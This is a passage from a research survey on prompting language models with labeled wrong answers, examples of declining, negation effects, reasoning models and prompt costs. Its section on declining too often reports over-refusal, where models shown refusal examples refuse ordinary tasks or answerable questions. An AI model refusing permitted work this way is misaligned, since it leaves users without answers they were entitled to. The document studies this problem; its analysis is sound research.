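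### True and false passages together

Search results can also contain a mix of unlabeled true and false claims. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) took 100 questions from TruthfulQA and kept those that each model answered correctly on its own, 74 for GPT-4o and 49 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each model then answered its remaining questions again with three passages in the prompt. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones in a confident, encyclopedic style. The table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong.

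| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The numbers in the first row are surprisingly high, perhaps because an automatic search picked the true passages and some may have been incomplete or irrelevant. Only the increase from this row can be due to false passages. With one false passage, each model got about three more answers wrong, which could be chance, while with three, GPT-4o got about 14 more wrong.

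In one case, a model correctly answered that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but changed its answer to 97 billion when two of the passages were false. The prompt included an instruction to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted, but no guidance on how to recognize it.

A more explicit warning may not be enough either. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) used a prompt that described the retrieved text as possibly misleading and asked for the factually correct answer. They compared ordinary decoding with a method that shifts the word probabilities toward those the model would produce without the text. With the same prompts, their method improved accuracy by up to 65.4 percentage points on questions where the text was false. In the case with the largest gain, ordinary decoding can have been right at most 34.6% of the time.

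### How models process negation

A label such as "Incorrect answer" works only if the model applies it to the words that follow. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models apply negation mainly by representing the alternative, so that "not gas" becomes something like "solid", and to a lesser extent by suppressing the negated concept. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that the attention heads that support an answer to a plain question attend less to that answer when the question is negated.

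Models therefore register negation but still often answer negative questions wrongly. They can presumably find an alternative more easily when there is an obvious opposite. For example, "not gas" suggests a solid or a liquid, while "not Sydney" could mean any other city.

Telling a model to avoid an idea can also leave that idea active. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) tested nine open models and found that an instruction not to mention something could make the model more likely to mention it, especially if related text followed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be detected in a model's internal activity. The concept was easiest to detect after a plain mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress it, and much harder if the prompt had never mentioned it.

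*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases in which a model used a word it had been told to avoid, with an instruction such as "Do not say Paris". In 39.9% of these failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not enough to prevent its use. In 32.9%, the instruction made little difference, and in the remaining 27% or so, it made the word more likely. The experiments tested instructions to avoid a word, so they are only indirect evidence about how models respond to wrong answers in demonstrations.

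### What the label has to do

Quoting a wrong answer can make it more likely, and the label has to reverse this increase. Let o be the odds of a particular false answer against the right one when the prompt has no examples. Suppose that quoting the false answer multiplies these odds by c, and that labeling it as wrong multiplies them by s. The new odds are

o × c × s,

so the label protects the model only if s is less than 1/c.

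Suppose a model asked for the capital of Turkey gives Istanbul a probability of 30% and Ankara 60%, so o = 0.5. If an example quotes "Istanbul" as a wrong answer, with c = 4 and s = 1/3, the odds of Istanbul over Ankara rise to 0.67, so the warning makes the error more likely. With s = 1/8, the odds fall to 0.25.

If the example also gives "Ankara" as the right answer, copying makes that answer more likely too. If both answers gain equally, c cancels out and even a weak label helps. But this requires an example that contains the right answer to the user's question, and most contrastive prompts don't have one.

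The wrong answers in the examples usually don't fit the new question, so the model is unlikely to copy them. It probably won't name Sydney as the capital of Turkey, for example, however often the prompt mentions Sydney. The risk of copying is greater when the same few answers recur, as with yes-or-no questions or the categories in the experiment by Halawi and colleagues.

None of these studies measured c and s separately, but the results suggest that s can be small. In Dutta and colleagues' conversations, the odds of a false answer were 70/97 ≈ 0.72 with the assertion and 13/154 ≈ 0.08 with the unverified quotation, a reduction by a factor of about 8.5. But when Cheng and colleagues put a failed attempt in the prompt and labeled it as wrong, accuracy on the same question still fell on most test sets.

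The model also has to apply the label only to the quoted answer. In Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's experiment, the model began changing correct predictions as well as incorrect ones.

### Ways to lower the risk

The correct answer can go last, so that it is closer to the new question than the mistake is. Alazraki and colleagues used this order, while Chia and colleagues put the wrong explanation last, but their studies differ in too many other ways to show which order is better. Yao tried both orders with answers that the model wrote itself, and each order did better on one of two mathematics datasets.

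Dutta and colleagues tested whether the position of a false claim in a conversation matters. DeepSeek-R1 8B accepted the false answer in 18.8% of cases when the user applied all the pressure early, and in 71.2% when the pressure was spread over four messages. In a rerun, spreading the pressure out and putting it all in the last message gave almost the same result. For this model, a false claim seems to do more harm close to the question. But for Qwen 3.5 4B, spreading the pressure out was 27.3 points worse than putting it all at the end. The effect of position may depend on the model, and these tests did not use labeled examples.

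Another option is to use mistakes about subjects other than the one in the question. Liu and Chu's results support this, since false statements about the question's subject did much more damage than true statements about something else. But the two kinds of statement differed in truth as well as subject, so subject alone may not explain the difference. Niu and colleagues also found that even a false statement about another country could influence the answer.

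Examples that avoid the new question's subject may teach the model less than similar mistakes would, which is why Li and colleagues retrieved labeled answers to similar questions. A sensible compromise is to show the same kind of error with answers that could not be mistaken for the new one. If the new question is about the capital of Turkey, the prompt could include an example that labels Sydney "incorrect" and Canberra "correct" as the capital of Australia. An example about the largest city in Turkey would be a poor choice because it would label Ankara "incorrect" and Istanbul "correct".

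A prompt can also describe the error without quoting it, for instance by warning that the largest city is not always the capital. *Semantic Gravity Wells* recommends a similar change, from "Do not say Paris" to "Do not mention any cities". It predicts that this will help when naming the word makes the model more likely to say it, but leaves testing this to future work.

Two studies described earlier come close to testing this. Zhang and colleagues replaced wrong answers with general principles, but did not compare the principles with quoted errors. Gao and Das found that an analysis of a good and a bad answer worked about as well as the labeled pair, but only for matching people's preferences.

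## Examples of declining to answer set against examples of invention

Marking an answer as wrong does little to help a model that never learned the right one. The model can still avoid inventing an answer by declining to give one, and examples in the prompt can show it when to decline.

Some models rarely decline to answer on their own. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small on-device language model. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist, the model invented an answer 69.1% of the time. It declined only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, so it had plenty of room to be more cautious.

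### A prompt that shows when to decline

The second and third novels in this prompt do not exist:

```
Question: Who wrote the novel Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?
Correct answer: Philip K. Dick
Question: Who wrote the novel The Tin Bishops of Quarrow?
Incorrect answer: Iris Murdoch
Correct answer: I don't know of a novel with this title.
Question: Who wrote the novel The Ninth Lamp of Orvelle?
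Correct answer:
```

Most researchers leave examples of invented answers out of their prompts. These prompts are positive-only by the usual definition, because declining is the correct response to an unanswerable question. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) nevertheless calls a prompt with one answerable and one unanswerable example a "contrastive prompt", where the contrast is between two kinds of question.

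Showing a model who wrote one novel doesn't help it name who wrote another. A rule such as "name an author only if you recognize the book" applies to every title, so these examples, which teach the model when to answer, can help where corrected facts can't. The real novel in the prompt deliberately has an odd title because the model might otherwise learn to decline all odd titles.

The rule works only if the model has some signal of what it knows. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3-32B, an open model, to predict whether the model knew the answer to a factual question. Given one question that the model knew and one that it didn't, the classifier would rank them correctly more than 91% of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that models often show signs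 of recognizing an unanswerable question while they reason, and then answer it anyway. An example of declining could help them act on that recognition, but it can't help when a model has no way to distinguish a false memory from a true one.

### Questions that nobody can answer

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun et al., 2023) reports an early test of such examples. Its SelfAware dataset has 2,337 questions answerable from Wikipedia and 1,032 without a definite answer, such as what the fastest form of transportation will be in 2050. The models received each question either by itself, with an instruction that they could reply "The answer is unknown", or after three answerable and three unanswerable examples. One of the unanswerable examples asks how many 20-seat buses a class needs for 39 students and "several teachers".

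A program counted a reply as declining if part of it closely resembled one of 16 stock sentences, such as "We do not know." An F1 score measured how well the questions the model declined matched the unanswerable ones. Adding the six examples to the prompt improved the score of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, by 27.96% compared with giving it the question alone. GPT-4, given only the instruction, scored 75.47 on a sample of 100 questions, while two human volunteers averaged 84.93.

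Part of davinci's improvement may not come from recognizing unanswerable questions. A model that declined every question would score 2 × 1,032 / (3,369 + 1,032) ≈ 0.47, or 47 on this scale, so a model with a low score can improve just by declining more often. All three unanswerable examples also end with "the answer is unknown", one of the stock sentences, so a model that had previously expressed doubt in other words could raise its score by copying this phrase.

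The F1 score also doesn't count false answers to answerable questions as errors. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly, but its score depended only on whether it declined them. A model can also often identify SelfAware's unanswerable questions from their subject, such as what will happen in 2050, which nobody knows. A question about an obscure actor's birth year is harder because it looks ordinary and has an answer, so the model has to detect that it never learned that answer.

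### Five examples compared with none

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested a wider range of questions, about 2,900 in total. Some have a false premise, such as whether a banana or an orange comes from an apple tree. Others omit necessary information, such as a problem about the drying times of two varnishes that gives neither time. The prompt with examples had four answerable questions and one unanswerable one. The table gives percentages for three sizes of Qwen2.5, and the "wrong" column is what remains after subtracting right answers and abstentions.

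| Model and prompt | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Answerable: wrong | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, no examples | 71.9 | 11.5 | 16.6 | 56.9 |
| 32B, five examples | 70.8 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 66.2 |
| 7B, no examples | 62.4 | 12.7 | 24.9 | 47.2 |
| 7B, five examples | 58.8 | 12.5 | 28.7 | 45.9 |
| 3B, no examples | 48.8 | 18.8 | 32.4 | 9.4 |
| 3B, five examples | 50.4 | 23.2 | 26.4 | 59.2 |

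If half of the questions were unanswerable and every reply to them other than an abstention was false, the examples reduced false answers from 29.9% to 24.0% of all questions for the largest model and from 61.5% to 33.6% for the smallest. For the 7B model, false answers rose from 38.9% to 41.4%.

Format may explain part of the 3B model's improvement. Liang and colleagues required the words "I don't know" in a marked box, whereas *AbstentionBench* (2025), the source of most of their questions, also counts a reply that points out what is wrong with the question. On SelfAware, where they accepted other expressions of uncertainty, the same model declined 82.3% of the unanswerable questions without any examples.

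The examples also changed what the models wrote after declining. The 7B model declined no more often than before, but it declined and correctly explained the problem on 36.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 2.3%. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments with invalid reasoning, the demonstrations seem to have shown the model what a good reply looks like.

The examples came from a set of mostly mathematical problems, while the test also covered medicine, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so they are unlikely to have helped by supplying facts. But the study did not test a prompt with five answerable examples, which would have shown how much of the change came from the unanswerable one. In a pilot study, a single unanswerable example was enough to make the models decline, which suggests that it mattered.

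### Prompting compared with training

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, focused on facts that a particular model does not know. They asked two small models trivia questions several times each and sorted the questions by how often the model was right. They then compared three methods:

- The prompting baseline was an instruction to reply "I don't know" to questions the model couldn't answer. It had no examples.
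- Ordinary training paired known questions with right answers and unknown questions with "I don't know".
- Contrastive training also pushed the model away from its own false answers, and away from "I don't know" when it knew the answer.

These are the results on 11,313 TriviaQA questions, as percentages of all questions. "Rightly declined" means the model declined to answer a question outside its knowledge.

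| Method | Llama 2 7B, right | Llama 2 7B, rightly declined | Mistral 7B, right | Mistral 7B, rightly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 50.8 | 5.9 |
| Ordinary training | 28.0 | 45.2 | 31.4 | 40.8 |
| Contrastive training | 37.3 | 40.9 | 24.4 | 49.0 |

Li and colleagues add the two percentages to get a "truthful rate". This rate was higher with contrastive training than with the instruction, rising from 66.9% to 78.2% for Llama and from 56.7% to 73.5% for Mistral. Llama kept almost all of its right answers, but Mistral lost more than half. The remaining responses include both false answers and needless abstentions, so the truthful rate doesn't show how much hallucination fell.

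A prompt with examples compares better with training. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the 3B model declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions with five examples in the prompt and 51.9% after ordinary training, although training made it five points more accurate on answerable questions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies, beat the prompt on both measures. The model then declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions and answered 57.2% of answerable ones correctly.

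A trained model may still need an instruction to decline unanswerable questions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers omitted the instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

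### Declining too often

Examples of declining can also make a model decline questions it could answer, a problem researchers call over-refusal. Similarly, TruthfulQA's "helpful" prompt reduced false answers mostly by making models give uninformative ones.

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often models refused ordinary tasks after seeing examples of refusals, though these refusals were for safety reasons rather than lack of knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the tasks without examples, 5.4% after three examples and 14.8% after twenty. Qwen3-30B-A3B refused only 0.8% after twenty. A model that sees only refusals may learn to always refuse, much as the model in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's experiment learned to change every label. Including answered questions among the examples should reduce this risk.

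Pan and colleagues used prompts containing ten example questions, varying both the wording of the instruction and the number of examples with the reply "UNANSWERED" (zero, one, four or six). To find out whether the models had declined the right questions, they asked the declined questions again and required an answer. From the results they estimated the Refusal Index, their name for the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline a harder question, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

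The four prompts changed how often five models declined SimpleQA questions much more than how well the models chose which ones to decline. The standard deviation across prompts averaged 39% of the mean for the rate of declining and 9% for the Refusal Index, which measures that choice. The prompts also had little effect on whether answers were correct. When a model answered the same question under two prompts, the answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time.

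The choice of examples may be why the index changed so little. The question of what year Baleka Mbete became Deputy President of South Africa has the answer 2008 in one prompt and "UNANSWERED" in another, so nothing about the question shows why a model should decline it. Such examples can teach a model to decline more often, but not which questions to decline. Examples about non-existent things, or about facts that the particular model gets wrong, would be more informative.

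### How the penalty for a wrong answer changes the verdict

Suppose a model answers every question in a set of 100 and gets 60 right. With a new prompt, it declines 30 of the questions, losing 10 right answers and avoiding 20 wrong ones. If it declined 30 questions at random, it would lose 18 right answers and avoid 12 wrong ones on average.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 60 | 40 | 0 |
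| New prompt | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 declined at random | 42 | 28 | 30 |

The new prompt halves the number of false answers but lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. With one point for a right answer and a penalty of L for a wrong one, as before, the total score changes from 60 − 40L to 50 − 20L.

| Penalty L | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
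| 3 | −60 | −10 |
| 9 | −300 | −130 |

The new prompt scores higher than the old one when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than half a point. With a penalty of 3 or more, both prompts score below zero, so the model would do better to decline every question. Declining at random improves on the old prompt only if the penalty is above 1.5, and then declining every question is even better. Abstentions are therefore useful only if they fall mainly on questions the model would get wrong.

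OpenAI gives a general rule for choosing the penalty. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some threshold t, the penalty has to be

L = t / (1 − t),

which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper lists 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) In the example, the model would have gotten a third of the declined questions right. A threshold of one third gives L = 0.5, the same break-even point as in the table.

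Under the same scoring, the effect of the five examples differed for each of the models that Liang and colleagues tested. If half of their questions were unanswerable, the 32B model would give about 0.6 fewer right answers per 100 questions with the examples, but also 5.9 fewer false ones, so its score would rise for any penalty above about 0.1. The 3B model's score would rise at any penalty, because it gave more right answers and fewer false ones. The 7B model's score would fall at any penalty.

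Differences between models can be much larger. On SimpleQA, Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 got 34% of questions right and declined 6%, leaving 60% wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got 9% right and declined 85%, leaving 6% wrong. GPT-4.1 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.46 points.

### Does it help to show the invented answer?

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of adding a line such as "Incorrect answer: Iris Murdoch" to a prompt. The prompts of Yin, Liang and Pan and their colleagues contained answers and abstentions, but no invented answers marked as wrong. Li and colleagues used a model's false answers as negative examples, but only in training. Compared with ordinary training, this contrastive training raised the truthful rate on TriviaQA by 5.0 points for Llama and 1.3 for Mistral. It also discouraged needless abstentions,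 so the gains may not come from the false answers.

The answer "I don't know of a novel with this title" already shows the model what to do. Adding the invented answer could help by making clear that a plausible guess is not acceptable, but the model might copy from it. After seeing Iris Murdoch's name, for example, it might attribute the next unfamiliar novel to her.

A proper test would compare three prompts with the same answerable examples. The first would add abstentions, the second would add the same abstentions and invented answers marked as wrong, and the third would replace the invented answers with more abstentions. The test questions would have to cover real but obscure books as well as invented ones. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a test set with a similar design, UnknownBench. The set includes answerable questions for comparison, and some of its unanswerable questions replace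 a noun with a non-existent concept.

*Stick to What You Know* reports two measures that would suit such a test. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and precision is the share of declined questions that are unanswerable. If a model declined 80 of 100 invented titles and 40 of 100 real ones, its recall would be 80% and its precision 80/120, or about 67%. Suppose that adding examples of invented answers raised recall to 90% but also made the model decline 60 real titles. Precision would fall to 60%, and the model would have become more cautious without getting better at telling real books from invented ones.

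## Worked examples in prompts for models trained to reason

Most of the experiments described so far tested models that answer immediately or after a short chain of thought. Many newer models are reasoning models, which are trained further to write long chains of thought before they answer. Correct examples in the prompt often lower the accuracy of these models, though the results conflict. No published experiment appears to have compared contrastive and positive-only prompts on a reasoning model while counting false answers, so we can mostly only infer whether the earlier findings apply to these models.

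### Why examples may matter less

A reasoning model has already learned from its own right and wrong answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training then uses the score

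Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If one of four attempts is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempt scores 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.6. Training makes the text of the right attempt more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. A model trained on many such comparisons may gain little from eight more in a prompt.

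Guo and colleagues also report that the model began to check its own work during this training. A reasoning model asked for the capital of Turkey may bring up Istanbul and reject it before answering, which is what a contrastive prompt is meant to achieve.

Examples can make a model reason less, because models imitate their format. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, adding three examples to the prompt lowered scores in mathematics and science but raised most models' scores in question answering and summarization. The examples contained only answers, and the researchers suspect that the models copied this format instead of working through the problems.

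### Tests with correct examples

Guo and colleagues write that few-shot prompting, or putting examples in a prompt, "consistently degrades" R1's performance. They recommend that users describe the problem and specify the output format instead of giving examples.

An earlier test with medical questions had a similar result. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview the 1,273 questions of MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The model scored 96.0% without examples and significantly lower with five. Across several medical tests, examples had mixed effects and lowered scores on average. These questions require factual knowledge, but they are multiple choice, so the model could not invent its own answer.

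*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used examples that should have been as helpful as possible. For each test question, a program found similar problems with long, high-quality solutions by R1. Five reasoning models answered questions from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All five did worse on both sets with examples than without them. On AIME, accuracy fell by about 6% to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA, it fell by 1% to 5% with one and by 4% to 8% with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so some of these drops amount to two or three problems, but it is unlikely that all five models did worse by chance.

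The solutions in these prompts were long, so a poor format can't explain the losses. Wang and colleagues blame them on the model copying from the examples and failing to adapt the method to the new problem. In one problem, chairs had to be chosen from a row so that no three adjacent chairs were all chosen. The example ruled out adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly applied that rule to the new problem.

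Wang and colleagues' other illustration is less convincing, because the step they treat as a mistake is correct. In a problem about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, the model took from an example the idea of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to 18. The digits add up to 36, and the number is divisible by 11 only if the digits in odd and even positions have the same sum. The model still had to make sure the last digit was even.

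A contrastive prompt would carry the same risk of copying, and the copied step could come from the wrong answer.

To prevent copying, Wang and colleagues had the model compare the example with the new question, write notes on which methods carried over, and then solve the problem with only the notes in the prompt. The table compares this method with prompting without examples, both for a single answer and for the most common of three answers.

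| Model and test | No example, one answer | Notes from an example | No example, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 51.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 39.0 | 40.3 | 40.1 |

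The notes helped, but having the model answer three times did about as well on GPQA and came within three points on AIME, a gap of less than one problem. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the extra computation.

### A study that found large gains

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave reasoning models five worked examples and found large improvements in mathematics. These are the percentages of correct answers on two competitions for smaller models trained on R1's output:

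| Model | AIME 2024, no examples → five | AMC 2023, no examples → five |
|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 6.7 → 20.0 | 17.5 → 57.5 |
| R1-8B | 36.7 → 23.3 | 62.5 → 50.0 |
| R1-14B | 6.7 → 33.0 | 15.0 → 70.0 |
| R1-32B | 10.0 → 43.3 | 20.0 → 57.5 |

The scores without examples are suspiciously low. R1-14B got 6.7% here but 50.0% on the following year's AIME in Wang and colleagues' test. Without examples, the models often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on one set of problems. On AIME 2024, R1-32B's reasoning was interrupted by phrases such as "Wait" an average of 414 times per problem. With five examples, the average fell to about three.

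The examples probably fixed a setup in which most of the models were not working properly. R1-8B, the only model in the table with a reasonable baseline score, lost accuracy on both competitions when given the examples. A weak baseline makes the examples look more useful than they are, as in Chia and colleagues' GPT-3.5 results.

Examples can also hurt models that don't reason at length, so reasoning training is not the only reason they lower scores. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about deliberately absurd situations, adding examples to the prompt lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 89% to 67% on one set of rules, and Gemma 2 27B's score fell to 7%. A newer version of R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98%.

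### Lessons from right and wrong attempts

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a contrastive test on recent models. It compared a prompt without examples, one with three correct worked solutions, and one with lessons from both successes and failures. To write the lessons, the model attempted training questions several times and compared the attempts. As in LEAP, the final prompt contained the lessons but not the wrong answers.

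| Test and model | No examples | Three correct solutions | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3 8B | 38.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma 4 E4B | 33.8 | 32.6 | 33.7 |
| HotpotQA, Ministral 3 8B | 23.1 | 27.1 | 24.1 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3 8B | 83.2 | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| MATH-500, Gemma 4 E4B | 67.7 | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| MATH-500, Ministral 3 8B | 87.5 | 68.1 | 88.3 |

On HotpotQA's factual questions, the lessons changed accuracy by at most about one point, roughly the variation between repeated runs. Correct solutions had larger effects in mathematics, from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 19. The lessons were safer there but rarely helped much. The table is only partial evidence about reasoning models, because Qwen3 and Gemma 4 have an optional mode for long reasoning, while this version of Ministral was tuned to follow instructions.

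The lessons helped more on MiddleMatch, a retrieval task, where they raised scores by 6 to 11 points over prompts without examples. Zhang and colleagues compared several such methods and found that they helped less when a model failed in many different ways (a correlation of −0.5). Case studies suggest that models have trouble extracting a general principle from unrelated mistakes. Some of the gains also came from following format instructions more closely, not from better reasoning. If contrastive prompts also help less when errors vary, they should work best on tasks where a model keeps making the same kind of error.

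### What examples might still add

Models still hallucinate when they reason at length, so prompting could reduce their errors. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME 2024 but answered only 30.1% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly. Its reasoning training used problems whose answers a program could check, and checking an answer doesn't teach the model facts it lacks.

Reasoning can even add false statements. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares Claude models with and without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for long reasoning. Thinking reduced Sonnet 4.6's hallucination rate from 2.8% to 1.1% on questions that careful reading could settle, but raised it from 19.7% to 24.0% on questions about what would happen next. Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate events.

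Results for factual recall are mixed. *PhantomBench* found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models about things that do not exist, although GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), longer reasoning reduced hallucinations for Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B but increased them for some other models. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes trivia questions that Qwen3 models answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it.

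A contrastive example can show a model what counts as an error in a particular job, which the model can't work out by reasoning. Suppose a hospital wants summaries of patients' notes that include only diagnoses a doctor has recorded. If a model sees that a patient had high blood sugar and writes that the patient "has diabetes", the inference is plausible, but by the hospital's standard it is a hallucination. One example with this sentence marked as wrong and "blood sugar was high" marked as right would make the rule clear. A plain instruction might work equally well for a rule this simple, but other standards are harder to put into words.

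Some evidence supports this use. In the experiment by Tamber and colleagues, o3-mini, a reasoning model, detected hallucinations much better when given labeled summaries of the same article. The labels could point directly to the false claims, but they also showed the model what the human annotators counted as unsupported.

Correct examples can also help when a model's usual assumptions are wrong for the task. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses images that contradict what models have learned to expect. Sixteen examples made the right answer much more probable on these images but hardly changed its probability on ordinary ones. Turning on the models' reasoning did not consistently increase the benefit of the examples.

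Examples are also useful for showing the model how to format its answer. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (2024) found that when o1-mini was given no examples, nearly 40% of its errors were answers in a format the grading program could not read. Fixing these errors would raise the score without making the model more truthful.

### What developers advise

OpenAI has become cautious about examples in prompts. Its *Reasoning best practices* guide for o3 and o4-mini, which it had listed under older products by May 2026, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding some only for more complex requirements. The guide warns that examples that don't closely match the instructions may produce poor results. The company's *GPT-5.5* guide, as of August 2026, similarly advises starting with the smallest prompt that works.

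Anthropic's advice on examples has changed. In 2024, *Multishot prompting* stated "More examples = better performance". By November 2025, *Best practices for prompt engineering* said that examples are not always necessary and cautioned that newer models attend closely to their details. As of June 2026, *Prompting best practices* still recommended three to five examples and said they work with extended thinking. A month later, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reported that examples of how to use a tool limit the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. The last two positions are compatible if examples help with format and tone but hinder a model that has to find its own method.

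Google's guidance is more favorable to examples. As of June 2026, Google Cloud's *Prompt design strategies* listed using examples as a best practice. As of May 2026, Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* advised users to experiment with the number of examples.

Anthropic also recommends telling a model what to do instead of what not to do. Its *Prompting best practices* suggests replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing paragraphs. Similarly, in its programming tool, Claude Code, the company replaced a rule against long comments with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code. Airoldi's *Google Gemini Prompting Guide Analysis* summarizes similar advice from Google about examples. The prompt should show a haiku that ends with a statement, instead of showing one that ends with a question and telling the model to avoid this.

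This advice fits the finding that naming an unwanted answer can make it more likely, but it is not evidence that contrastive prompts fail, because a contrastive pair already shows the model what to do by including the right answer. Neither OpenAI's guide for reasoning models nor Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives test results for its advice on examples. Anthropic reports that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models with no measurable loss on coding tests, but this result covers many kinds of instruction at once, and the tests did not measure factual errors.

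### What the examples cost

Developers charge by the token, so a longer prompt costs more. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Reusing recently stored (cached) input costs $0.20 per million tokens.

Suppose a prompt has eight demonstrations, each with a 60-token question and a 120-token correct answer. Adding a 120-token wrong answer to each increases the total from 1,440 tokens to 2,400. The table gives the cost of the demonstrations for a million questions, excluding the small cost of storing them.

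| | Positive-only | Contrastive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | 1,440 | 2,400 | 960 |
| Cost at the full price | $11,520 | $19,200 | $7,680 |
| Cost when cached | $288 | $480 | $192 |

Caching works only if the same examples precede every question and, at these prices, the questions arrive within five minutes of each other. Examples chosen separately for each question, as in the methods of Li and colleagues and of Zhao and Yu, would mostly cost full price.

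For a reasoning model, output usually costs more than input. If the model writes 2,000 tokens per question, including its reasoning, a million answers cost $80,000. Including the wrong answers in the prompt would add about a tenth of that at full price and almost nothing when cached. They could easily affect the cost more by changing the length of the reasoning, since 192 extra output tokens cost as much as 960 uncached input tokens.

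The same 960 tokens could hold 15 retrieved passages of 64 tokens, the length that Li and colleagues used. Passages differ from question to question, so the user pays the full price for them rather than the cached price, plus the cost of the search. The cached wrong answers cost $192, which would buy only 24 tokens of new evidence per question, or about one sentence.

A single retrieved sentence can still help more than contrastive examples if it contains the fact the user asked about. In *CounterRefine*, a second search made GPT-5 more accurate on SimpleQA, while lessons from past mistakes hardly changed the smaller models' scores on HotpotQA. These experiments differ too much to compare directly, and no study appears to have compared equal amounts of retrieved text and contrastive examples in a reasoning model's prompt.

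Examples of wrong answers are a better use of tokens than more retrieved passages when the model already has the evidence and keeps misusing it, as in the hospital's summaries. More passages would not help there and could do harm. OpenAI's guidance for o1, cited by Nori and colleagues, warned that too much retrieved text may lower performance.
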